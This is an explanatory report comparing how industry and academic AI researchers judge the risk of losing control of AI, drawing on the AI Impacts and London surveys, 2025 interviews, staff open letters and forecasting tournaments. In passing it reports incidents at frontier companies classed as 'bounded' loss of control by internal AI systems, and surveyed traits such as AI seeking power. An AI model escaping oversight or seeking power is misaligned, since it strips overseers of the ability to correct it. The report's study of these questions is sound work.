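Some of the AI Impacts questions relate more closely to control, although Grace and colleagues did not divide the answers by sector. They summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's description of the alignment problem, in which a highly capable system may deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who answered, 54% called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. However, respondents did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems.

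Those answers are consistent if respondents saw the danger as distant. The survey's forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, which left more than two decades to work on a hard problem.

In 2023, 61% of respondents also thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Grace and colleagues also asked about eleven traits that some advanced systems might have in 2043. The median respondent gave only one of them, taking actions to attain power, a less than even chance.

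These answers date from 2023, when 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 39% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ, since a person can want frontier companies to slow down while hoping for faster progress elsewhere in AI. Still, the 2023 figures are a poor guide to how worried either sector is today.

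AI Impacts has also published its 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a headline that sums up the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The medians by sector above are from 2023, when most respondents had known about ChatGPT for less than a year.

### What AI researchers in the London survey worried about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about their worries without asking for probabilities. The team, based at University College London, collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed a random sample of 99,516 in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the other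 23% worked in industry or the public sector.

The central question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, placing some answers in two or three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). About 150 people (4.0%) mentioned alignment and control, and about 125 (3.4%) mentioned existential risk.

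O'Donovan and colleagues present the figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to speculative, long-term dangers. The figure is too low as a measure of concern about control, because the team spread such concerns over several categories. Besides existential risk and alignment and control, there were categories for a lack of human oversight (1.9%) and for the disempowerment of people through automation (1.0%). The four add up to 10.3%, about the same as malicious use. The true share is somewhat smaller if some answers were counted in more than one of these categories. Some of these concerns are about passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions.

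#### Differences between sectors

O'Donovan and colleagues tested whether researchers' worries differed by sector. Industry researchers were more likely than academics to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and less likely to name the environment (0% against 2%, after rounding). The team describes no difference for existential risk or for alignment and control, so the shares naming these worries are probably similar in the two sectors, though the paper does not give them.

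So few people named existential risk that the test could have missed a real difference between sectors. If 23% of the 3,718 answers came from firms, the most the sample allows, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.7 percentage points. A difference between 3.2% in universities and 4.2% in firms would then not be statistically significant, even though the share in firms would be nearly a third higher.

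These worries were more closely related to how capable respondents expected AI to become. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable and 1% of those who did not. Low concern may therefore reflect doubt that AI will become so capable more than confidence that it can be controlled.

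The sectors disagreed most clearly about whether the public is too worried about AI's risks, with researchers in firms more likely than those elsewhere to agree that it is. About equal shares in each sector agreed that most people do not understand the potential risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

The difference could mean that researchers in industry see less risk, or that they have a different view of what the public fears, since answering the question requires judging both. Someone who thinks AI is harmless could agree that people worry too much, but so could someone who thinks the public is preoccupied with killer robots and ignores subtler failures of control. The statement also doesn't specify which risks it covers. An engineer might find public fears about copyright or electricity use excessive and still doubt that anyone can control a much more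 capable system.

In Field's survey, people in industry were also slightly more likely than academics to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, though chance could easily explain that gap. Industry researchers' higher medians for good outcomes in the AI Impacts survey fit this pattern. Together, the three surveys suggest that researchers in industry are somewhat more optimistic about AI and less patient with public alarm, but don't give a lower probability of catastrophe.

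### Why a main worry is not a probability

The two large surveys seem to conflict, but they measure different things, and their results could both be true of the same researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines turned the AI Impacts results into a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That figure is the probability a typical researcher gave. The London survey instead measured the share of researchers who named existential risk as their main worry, which was only 3.4%.

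A researcher who gives human extinction a probability of 5% and is almost certain that AI will spread misinformation may well name misinformation when asked for a single worry, because it is already happening or because they feel able to do something about it. If everyone in the field answered this way, the median probability of extinction would be 5% and nobody would name extinction as their main worry.

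The AI Impacts respondents answered much like this. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 79% for the manipulation of public opinion and 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. These are close to the top worries in London. Respondents did not have to choose just one concern, so they could express these and still put a noticeable probability on extinction.

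An older survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), covered researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. It asked whether they agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of the 327 respondents agreed and 64% disagreed. "Plausible" has no fixed numerical meaning, so two people who both put the chance at 3% could have given opposite answers.

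The table shows how much the apparent level of alarm depends on what researchers have to answer.

| Question | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How likely are extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists? | 2023 | 58% gave at least 5% |
| Is an AI catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war plausible this century? | 2022 | 36% agreed |
| Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 2024 | 9% said they do |
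| What one thing most worries you about AI? | 2024 | 3.4% named existential risk |

The 9% comes from the London survey, in which 87% of researchers thought that the benefits outweigh the risks or balance them. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who found that about 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. They also cite the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 1,013 AI experts, who were more optimistic about AI than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation. Like a researcher's main worry, a wish for regulation isn't a clear sign of doubt that humans can control AI, since people also want rules for technologies they know how to control.

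Industry and academia can be usefully compared only within a single survey. These surveys ask different questions, so comparing industry in one with academia in another would mostly measure the differences between the questions. The AI Impacts survey is the only large one here that reports both a probability of catastrophe and the respondents' sector.

### The dispute over the AI Impacts questions

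O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts framed its survey in a way that makes its findings less valuable. They object that AI Impacts treated researchers as experts who could predict the future, and that it, rather than the respondents, raised the idea of human extinction and then asked for a probability. In their view, this "probabilistic, predictive and expert framing" reveals little about researchers' uncertainty or the variety of their opinions, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

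Grace replied to criticisms of the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, and compared it directly with the London survey, whose results Tech Brew (2025) had covered in April. Several of Grace's arguments are relevant to the complaint about framing, though Grace does not address it point by point.

Grace points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Respondents could also assign all their probability to good outcomes. Several thousand people answered some version of both kinds of question about catastrophe, and the median was 5% for every version except one, where it was 10%. If a particular phrase had produced the 5%, changing it should have moved the median more.

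This is a good answer to the charge that one badly worded question produced the result, but a weaker one to the London team's objection. Every version includes human extinction and requires a number, so varying the details cannot show what researchers would have said unprompted. However, the London question does not measure how likely researchers think extinction is, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to prepare for it.

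#### Whether worried people were more likely to respond

The survey may also have attracted people who were already worried. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but argues that there were too few of them to matter. About 10% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and Grace treats this as a rough upper limit on the share from the AI safety community. Stronger evidence comes from people who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, among whom the median was still 5%. They are unlikely to have joined a survey on "AI progress" in order to warn about such machines.

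Few people quit when they reached the alarming questions either, since 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Some researchers may still have stayed away on principle. AI Impacts asked people who declined to take part in the 2024 round why they had declined, and 2 of the 12 who answered said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that motive is.

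Grace also argues that the London survey had the weaker method, citing its response rate of 4%, against 15% for AI Impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% because they counted all 7,595 people who started the survey, while Grace counted only the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. The fairest comparison is the share of people who finished, which was about 5% of those emailed for the London survey and 14% for AI Impacts. The London team did not pay its respondents, which probably explains part of the gap.

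A higher response rate limits how skewed a sample can be, but 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted still did not answer. Neither team can rule out that nonrespondents hold different views. The London team says that people interested in questions like theirs are unlikely to represent AI researchers perfectly.

#### What a respondent means by 5%

Some respondents may also be unused to very small probabilities and might write 5% when they mean "almost certainly not". Grace discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which members of the public saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then estimated extinction risk in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who saw the ordinary question.

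Grace thinks this is unlikely to explain the AI Impacts result. A person whose real estimate was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is unlikely that all of them meant a tiny probability. Grace still lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions among the survey's main weaknesses, along with uncertainty about what respondents were picturing. Some respondents commented on outcomes other than literal extinction. This second weakness is more serious for beliefs about control, because permanent disempowerment might come from an AI system that nobody can stop or from a government that controls its AI perfectly.

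#### What the dispute means for the comparison of sectors

Leading questions could hide a difference between industry and academia if the wording drew people in both sectors towards the same answer. A researcher who has never estimated the chance of human extinction may settle on 5% because it sounds small without sounding dismissive. Two groups with different attitudes but no worked-out estimates could then produce the same median. If the wording instead raised everyone's answer by the same amount, the difference between the sectors would stay the same.

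The London survey offers some protection against this because its open question suggested no number and no danger. O'Donovan and colleagues still report no difference between sectors in how often researchers named existential risk or control. Two methods with different weaknesses therefore suggest a small gap or none. Their agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because so few London respondents named either worry that the survey could have missed a moderate gap.

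### Who counts as "industry"

Grace and colleagues invited people with papers at leading venues, and the London team invited people who had posted preprints, so neither could have invited an engineer who trains models at a frontier AI company but publishes nothing. O'Donovan and colleagues expect AI researchers' voices to become harder to hear as companies, which have reasons for secrecy, come to dominate the field.

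Industry researchers who publish may also resemble academics more than their colleagues do, since they write for the same conferences and their employers allow them to discuss their work. If so, surveys of authors will understate the difference between universities and companies. They could instead overstate it if engineers who do not publish are more worried than those who do.

Most of the industry respondents also may not work on frontier models. The AI Impacts venues cover all of AI, and the London sample includes people who apply AI in other sciences and engineering.

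A small group of frontier engineers would shift an industry average only slightly, and might not move the median at all, however extreme their views. Suppose they make up a tenth of industry respondents and the rest answer like the whole AI Impacts sample, in which 42% answered below 5% and 38% answered 10% or more. If every frontier engineer answered 0%, the share of industry answers below 5% would rise to about 48%, and the median would still be 5%. If they all answered 50%, the share at 10% or more would rise to about 44%, and the median would probably still be 5%.

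## How do researchers inside frontier AI companies differ from academics?

In interviews from 2025, researchers at frontier AI companies were more likely than academics to see a clear path to AI that can do AI research. It is unclear whether they are also more or less confident that humans can control AI, because no published survey appears to have asked the people who train frontier models how likely control is to fail. The available evidence is indirect and consists of the interviews, some staff surveys on other subjects, and statements that staff have signed or made in public.

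### The 2025 interviews

Surveys of published authors reach few people at frontier companies, so Severin Field, who ran the off-switch survey, and two colleagues approached people there directly. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), they invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at a frontier company, four had left one, and nine were academics, including five doctoral students. The other five worked at large technology companies, a startup and non-profits. The study describes all eleven current and former frontier-company researchers as "research scientists", so readers can't tell who trained models and who worked on alignment.

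The team found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", a process in which AI designs better AI ever faster. Another eight came from workshops, some about self-improving models, at two machine learning conferences. The last ten came through recommendations and personal contacts, including some from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers that also funded the study. The academics had often given little thought to explosive AI progress, but they were not a random sample, so they may not be typical of academics in general. The company researchers may also be unusual, since people with links to an alignment programme could be more worried than their colleagues.

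Field grouped similar remarks from the transcripts under themes, but nobody repeated the work independently to check whether they would group them the same way. For the charts that compare affiliations, the team used the language model Claude to classify each participant's position from the transcript. The published example prompt also included the kind of organisation the participant worked for. This could have biased Claude towards classifying company researchers' ambiguous answers as bullish, which would exaggerate the gap. Leaving the affiliation out of the prompt would have avoided this problem.

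The totals also depend on how the team counted the answers. The paper's abstract reports that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced research systems for internal use. In the main results, 10 of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such systems internal, and another six thought it would depend on the circumstances.

### A divide over capability

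Company researchers mostly thought that steady improvements to existing methods would lead to AI that can do AI research. They typically expected models to become very good at programming, then take over parts of research projects, and finally run whole projects alone. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance. The four former company researchers held mixed views.

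Affiliation did not determine the researchers' answers. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, while one company researcher thought progress would require a "quantum leap". Sixteen participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, such as limits on computing power or data. Only nine academics took part, so at least seven of the sixteen came from outside academia.

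The groups are also small enough that chance alone could produce a large gap between them. For example, six of the seven current company researchers and three of the nine academics might have seen a clear path. If affiliation made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur in about 6% of such samples.

The interviewers asked what risks might come from automating AI research and how those risks compared with others, but they did not ask whether people could control advanced AI. Twenty of the 25 participants named this automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 transcripts, Field and colleagues found the fear that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

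Those 17 transcripts are weak evidence about control. The theme covers slow regulation and slow institutions as well as AI that nobody can correct. The interviewers had also introduced a related idea by defining an intelligence explosion as a process that eventually "no longer requires human intervention". And the team did not divide the 17 by affiliation, so they could include all seven current company researchers or none of them.

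A company researcher who expects advanced AI can also sound more worried than an academic who doubts it will come, even if both think it would be equally hard to control. Expectations about how fast AI will improve affect beliefs about control more directly, because slower improvement gives people more chances to notice and correct problems. Here too, participants did not always match their group's stereotype. One company researcher objected to the "all or nothing" picture of self-improving AI and expected gradual change. One professor predicted that humans would become the bottleneck in research and that companies would try to remove them "by all means", which would be a passive loss of control.

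AI systems have taken over much more of the companies' research since the 2025 interviews. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day. It also classes a series of incidents this year, all involving AI systems in use inside the companies, as "bounded" loss of control, a more serious level than deviation. The growth in agents' work supports the company researchers' forecast for the early stages of automation, but it is less informative about the groundbreaking ideas the doctoral student had in mind. The academics may have changed their minds too, so the gap could be smaller today than it was in the interviews.

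### How participants explained the divide

Participants offered all three kinds of explanation: exposure, selection and incentives. A former company researcher credited first-hand experience, saying that people inside the companies remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and remember the arguments against further progress that turned out to be false. Company researchers also mentioned selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

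One professor said that academics treat scepticism as a sign of knowledge. A doctoral student said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion at a university risks sounding like "a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought that academics avoid the topic for fear of losing funding, whereas company leaders encourage staff to discuss it. If these accounts are right, concern for reputation makes it easier for company researchers to take the idea seriously and for academics to dismiss it.

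These explanations are useful as hypotheses, but people are poor judges of what caused their own beliefs. Someone who expected rapid AI progress before joining a company would probably see each new model as confirmation, and years later might sincerely attribute the belief to that experience. Participants also had a reason to cite the evidence they had seen rather than their employer's need for investors, because the first explanation is more flattering.

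An explanation is more credible when it reflects badly on the person giving it. Company researchers gained nothing by saying that the companies attract believers, and the professor was describing a habit of their own profession. These admissions make it more likely that the effects exist, but they don't show how large the effects are. All three effects would produce the same gap between company researchers and academics, so the gap alone isn't evidence for one over another.

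Former company researchers are the most promising comparison because they have worked inside a company but no longer depend on its salary. If experience alone produced confidence in a clear path, they should resemble current staff. Their views were mixed, but there were only four of them, and some may have left because they already disagreed with their colleagues.

Participants generally said their colleagues shared their views. This could be due to shared experience or to years of talking to the same people, but either way, the seven current company researchers may not have formed their views independently. More importantly, participants were explaining why people disagree about automated research, not about controllability. Someone could join a company because they believe in fast progress and still doubt that anyone can control the resulting systems.

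### Staff surveys about other questions

Frontier companies survey their own staff, but the published results concern what AI can do. In early 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. The staff considered whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found the survey poorly suited to that purpose.

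The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. Staff also read in the survey's introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. Five people at first chose something other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers. Four ended up below 50%, and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the survey.

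In April, Anthropic asked 18 staff members about a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that discussing the question with the respondents would lower these numbers, as it had for the previous model, but held no such discussions this time.

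METR's criticisms also matter for surveys about control, although neither of these surveys covers that topic. If a company asked its staff whether it could lose control of its models, then privately questioned those who said yes, it would learn little about what its staff believe. An outside organisation that guaranteed anonymity and let people enter any percentage would get better answers.

In its *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic asked 132 of its engineers and researchers how they use Claude, which team they are on, whether their role is mainly research or engineering, and when they joined the company. This is most of the background information needed to study how roles shape beliefs about control within the company. Adding a question about whether AI systems are controllable would let Anthropic compare the views of its training and alignment teams. It could also use the joining dates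 to check whether long-serving staff differ from new ones, although any difference could reflect who stays as well as what they learn from the work.

Bensinger's 2021 survey comes closer to the right question, and some of its respondents worked at OpenAI. But its results don't show what engineers who train AI models believe in general. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports that a colleague posted the survey in an OpenAI chat channel with 85 members and asked only those who did research on long-term AI topics to reply. No respondent named DeepMind as their employer.

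### Statements that staff have signed

Staff have collectively expressed concern about control at least twice. In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter mainly about protection for staff who speak out. They listed loss of control of autonomous AI systems among the risks and said it could result in human extinction. They were also hopeful that companies could adequately reduce the risks, given enough guidance from scientists, policymakers and the public.

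A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories the day after its publication, and the blogger Simon Willison reported 1,324 in early August. The signatories see a real risk that AI development will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they do not ask for a pause.

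So many signatures make it hard to argue that only alignment teams worry about control, but a person can want the option of slowing down without thinking loss of control is likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed despite believing that progress was not yet dangerously fast. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, thought an attempt to slow AI could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to one that governments improvised in a crisis.

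*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list, shows the 1,134 people who had signed by the end of the first day. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They included recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers. Many gave only their employer or the title "Member of Technical Staff", so it is hard to tell what work they do. For example, Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic (the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of data), uses the same title as Joe Carlsmith, who has written about restraining AI development for safety.

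Nobody can calculate what share of training engineers signed without knowing how many people each team employs. The chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI all signed, so signing was not an act of defiance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some staff may have signed partly because their leaders had. Others seem to have thought it risky to sign openly, as nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names.

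### Training staff, alignment staff and executives

Seventy signatories added public comments, and some of them gave enough detail to identify their roles. The table summarises seven of these comments.

| Signatory | Role | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Joseph, Anthropic | Leads pretraining | Models do more of the work every month, and a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society |
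| David Clyde, OpenAI | Pretraining | Afraid of every path he can see without a negotiated slowdown soon |
| Ethan Perez, Anthropic | Leads an alignment team | Safety teams already have to sprint and will meet problems that need more time |
| Zachary Kenton, Google | Leads an oversight team | Oversight is a tractable problem, but making it robust needs more research and time |
| Xerxes Dotiwalla, Google | AI safety and alignment | Tests can show that an AI behaves well, but not yet that it will keep doing so when it matters |
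| Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI | Chief scientist | Society may not be ready, and the social and safety risks will be unprecedented |
| Dawn Song, Meta | Vice president of AI research | Self-improving AI could outpace people's ability to understand and govern it |

The two people who work on pretraining wrote about the pace of progress, but neither said whether people could control the resulting systems. The alignment researchers were more specific about control, but they were not all more pessimistic. Kenton thinks the oversight problem can be solved, while Clyde sounds frightened. These comments don't fit a simple split between builders who trust AI and safety researchers who distrust it.

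The comments also can't support a different general account. Only about 6% of signatories commented, and the signatories had chosen to sign, so staff with no worries are missing. At least four other OpenAI signatories had pretraining in their job titles, so concern among training staff extends beyond Joseph and Clyde, but this doesn't show how common it is.

Some senior staff have been more direct elsewhere. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. This is a judgment about control rather than capability, and it covers only the methods available now. Pachocki could still believe that researchers will solve the problem if companies slow down.

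Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Jacob Coxon, whose 10% estimate had started that debate, had worked on model training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

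An alignment leader and a training researcher at the same company thus gave similar estimates of the chance of extinction within a decade. But both had chosen to speak out, one while resigning, and their estimates depend on how soon advanced AI arrives as well as on whether it can be controlled. Most training engineers at frontier companies have neither signed a statement nor given an estimate, and no public data exist on what they believe about control. They may be silent because they are confident that AI can be controlled, or merely because they are cautious about discussing their employer.

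## What do forecasting tournaments show about roles, and has any group been more accurate?

AI specialists put the risk of an AI catastrophe much higher than skilled generalist forecasters do. But computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people in industry make much the same forecasts about AI progress. The specialists have been less wrong than the generalists about how fast AI would improve. Almost none of the questions with known answers concern control, so this is not evidence that specialists are more accurate about it.

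### What a tournament adds to a survey

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events that the organisers have defined in advance, explain their reasons in writing and can win money for accuracy. Once the outcome is known, the organisers score the forecasts, often with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not). If an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. Lower scores are better, and people get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. The surveys of AI researchers described earlier did not score answers, so respondents lost nothing by writing 5% without much thought.

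The definitions also have to be precise. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs most of the tournaments on AI risk, asked in 2026 when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count, because the models were already public. In an ordinary survey, respondents would have differed on whether it counted.

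These advantages shrink as forecasts look further ahead. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 today, so organisers who ask about extinction this century have to reward something other than accuracy.

### The 2022 tournament

The Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, finishing just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were either superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in past tournaments, or experts on threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these numbers are probably swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the others worked on subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

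Participants first made forecasts in private. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. The method assumes that people who understand a question well can also predict what other well-informed people will conclude.

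#### The AI figure and the all-causes figure

The tournament's best-known result is the gap between experts and superforecasters on human extinction by 2100. People often misquote it because 6% appears twice in the results, as the AI experts' first estimate of extinction caused by AI and as all the experts' final estimate of extinction from any cause. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), even Karger, who helped run the tournament, once gave 6% and 1% as the AI figures, although he had given the correct ones earlier. The table lists the two sets of estimates separately.

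| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction: first, private estimate | 6% | 0.5% |
| AI causes human extinction: final estimate | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction from any cause: final estimate | 6% | 1% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years: final estimate | 12% | 2.13% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of people within five years: final estimate | 20% | 9% |

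In the rows about AI, "experts" means the AI specialists. In the rows about any cause, it means experts from every field.

Over months of discussion, the gap on AI extinction fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio between the two groups' forecasts fell only from twelve to eight. Karger thought persuasion or growing news coverage of AI safety could have narrowed the gap. He also distrusted the statistical significance of the change, because the calculation assumes that participants forecast independently, and they had spent months in teams.

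The two groups gave nearly the same probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, about 0.004%, so the experts were not more fearful about everything. Scientists have a long record of asteroid impacts to work from, but no comparable record for AI.

#### How much of the gap is about control

In the tournament, extinction meant a human population below 5,000. This excludes futures in which people survive but can never regain control of AI, so the extinction forecasts reflect beliefs about control even less accurately than ordinary existential risk estimates do.

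The two groups also differed somewhat over when advanced AI would arrive, with a median date of 2046 for the AI experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. They disagreed more about its effects. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and AI experts put it at 6%. The same respondents' earlier estimates for extinction from AI were 0.225% and 2% respectively. The ratio between the groups fell from about nine to six, which suggests that different expectations about the arrival of AGI explain only a small part of the gap.

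However, the comparison is flawed because the earlier question was about human extinction caused by AI, while the later one didn't specify a cause. Superforecasters' estimate for extinction from any cause had been 1% all along, so their higher answer may partly reflect the risk of nuclear war and pandemics.

The participants' written arguments are more informative about control than their numerical estimates. According to Hadshar's summary, participants with low estimates expected AI safety research to keep growing, AI systems to help with it, and people to avoid giving AI control of critical systems because the danger would be obvious. Those with high estimates replied that safety research was falling behind AI development, that people would hand over critical systems because it would be so much more efficient, and that there might be few chances to correct mistakes if AI improved suddenly.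 The two sides disagreed about both active and passive loss of control. They also disagreed about whether an AI could physically kill everyone, including people in remote places, but that is a question about damage rather than control.

#### What reciprocal scoring rewarded

Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five AI experts. If the score is a good guide to accuracy, this favours the sceptics.

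Superforecasters' advantage in predicting other people's forecasts may instead reflect how well they knew one another. They were no better than experts at predicting what experts would say. They did better only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had often discussed forecasts with one another. Predicting colleagues' views on AI accurately does not show that those views are correct.

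*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how much long-range risk others saw. Karger and colleagues think the pattern fits people who look for confirming evidence when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. It also fits people who sincerely expect AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable, since they would have no reason to make extreme forecasts for the years before that.

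#### Who took part

The experts were not a random sample of AI researchers. In a survey of participants, 42% of experts from all fields and 9% of superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and takes existential risk seriously. But Karger suspected that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. Three superforecasters declined because they did not think the risks were real.

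The "AI expert" group also combined people from universities, companies and other organisations. The tournament therefore compares AI specialists with non-specialists, but does not show whether training engineers and alignment researchers would disagree.

### Eight weeks of argument between concerned and sceptical forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried to find out why the gap had survived. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to identify the source of their disagreement. The organisers recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were all specialists, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were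 specialists.

Participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups disagreed about the likelihood of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years.

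| Median answer | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100: at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100: at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The organisers chose people with opposing views, so the 250-fold gap at the start does not show how much the field disagrees. How little the gap narrowed is more informative. Even the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% was not mainly a response to the sceptics. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

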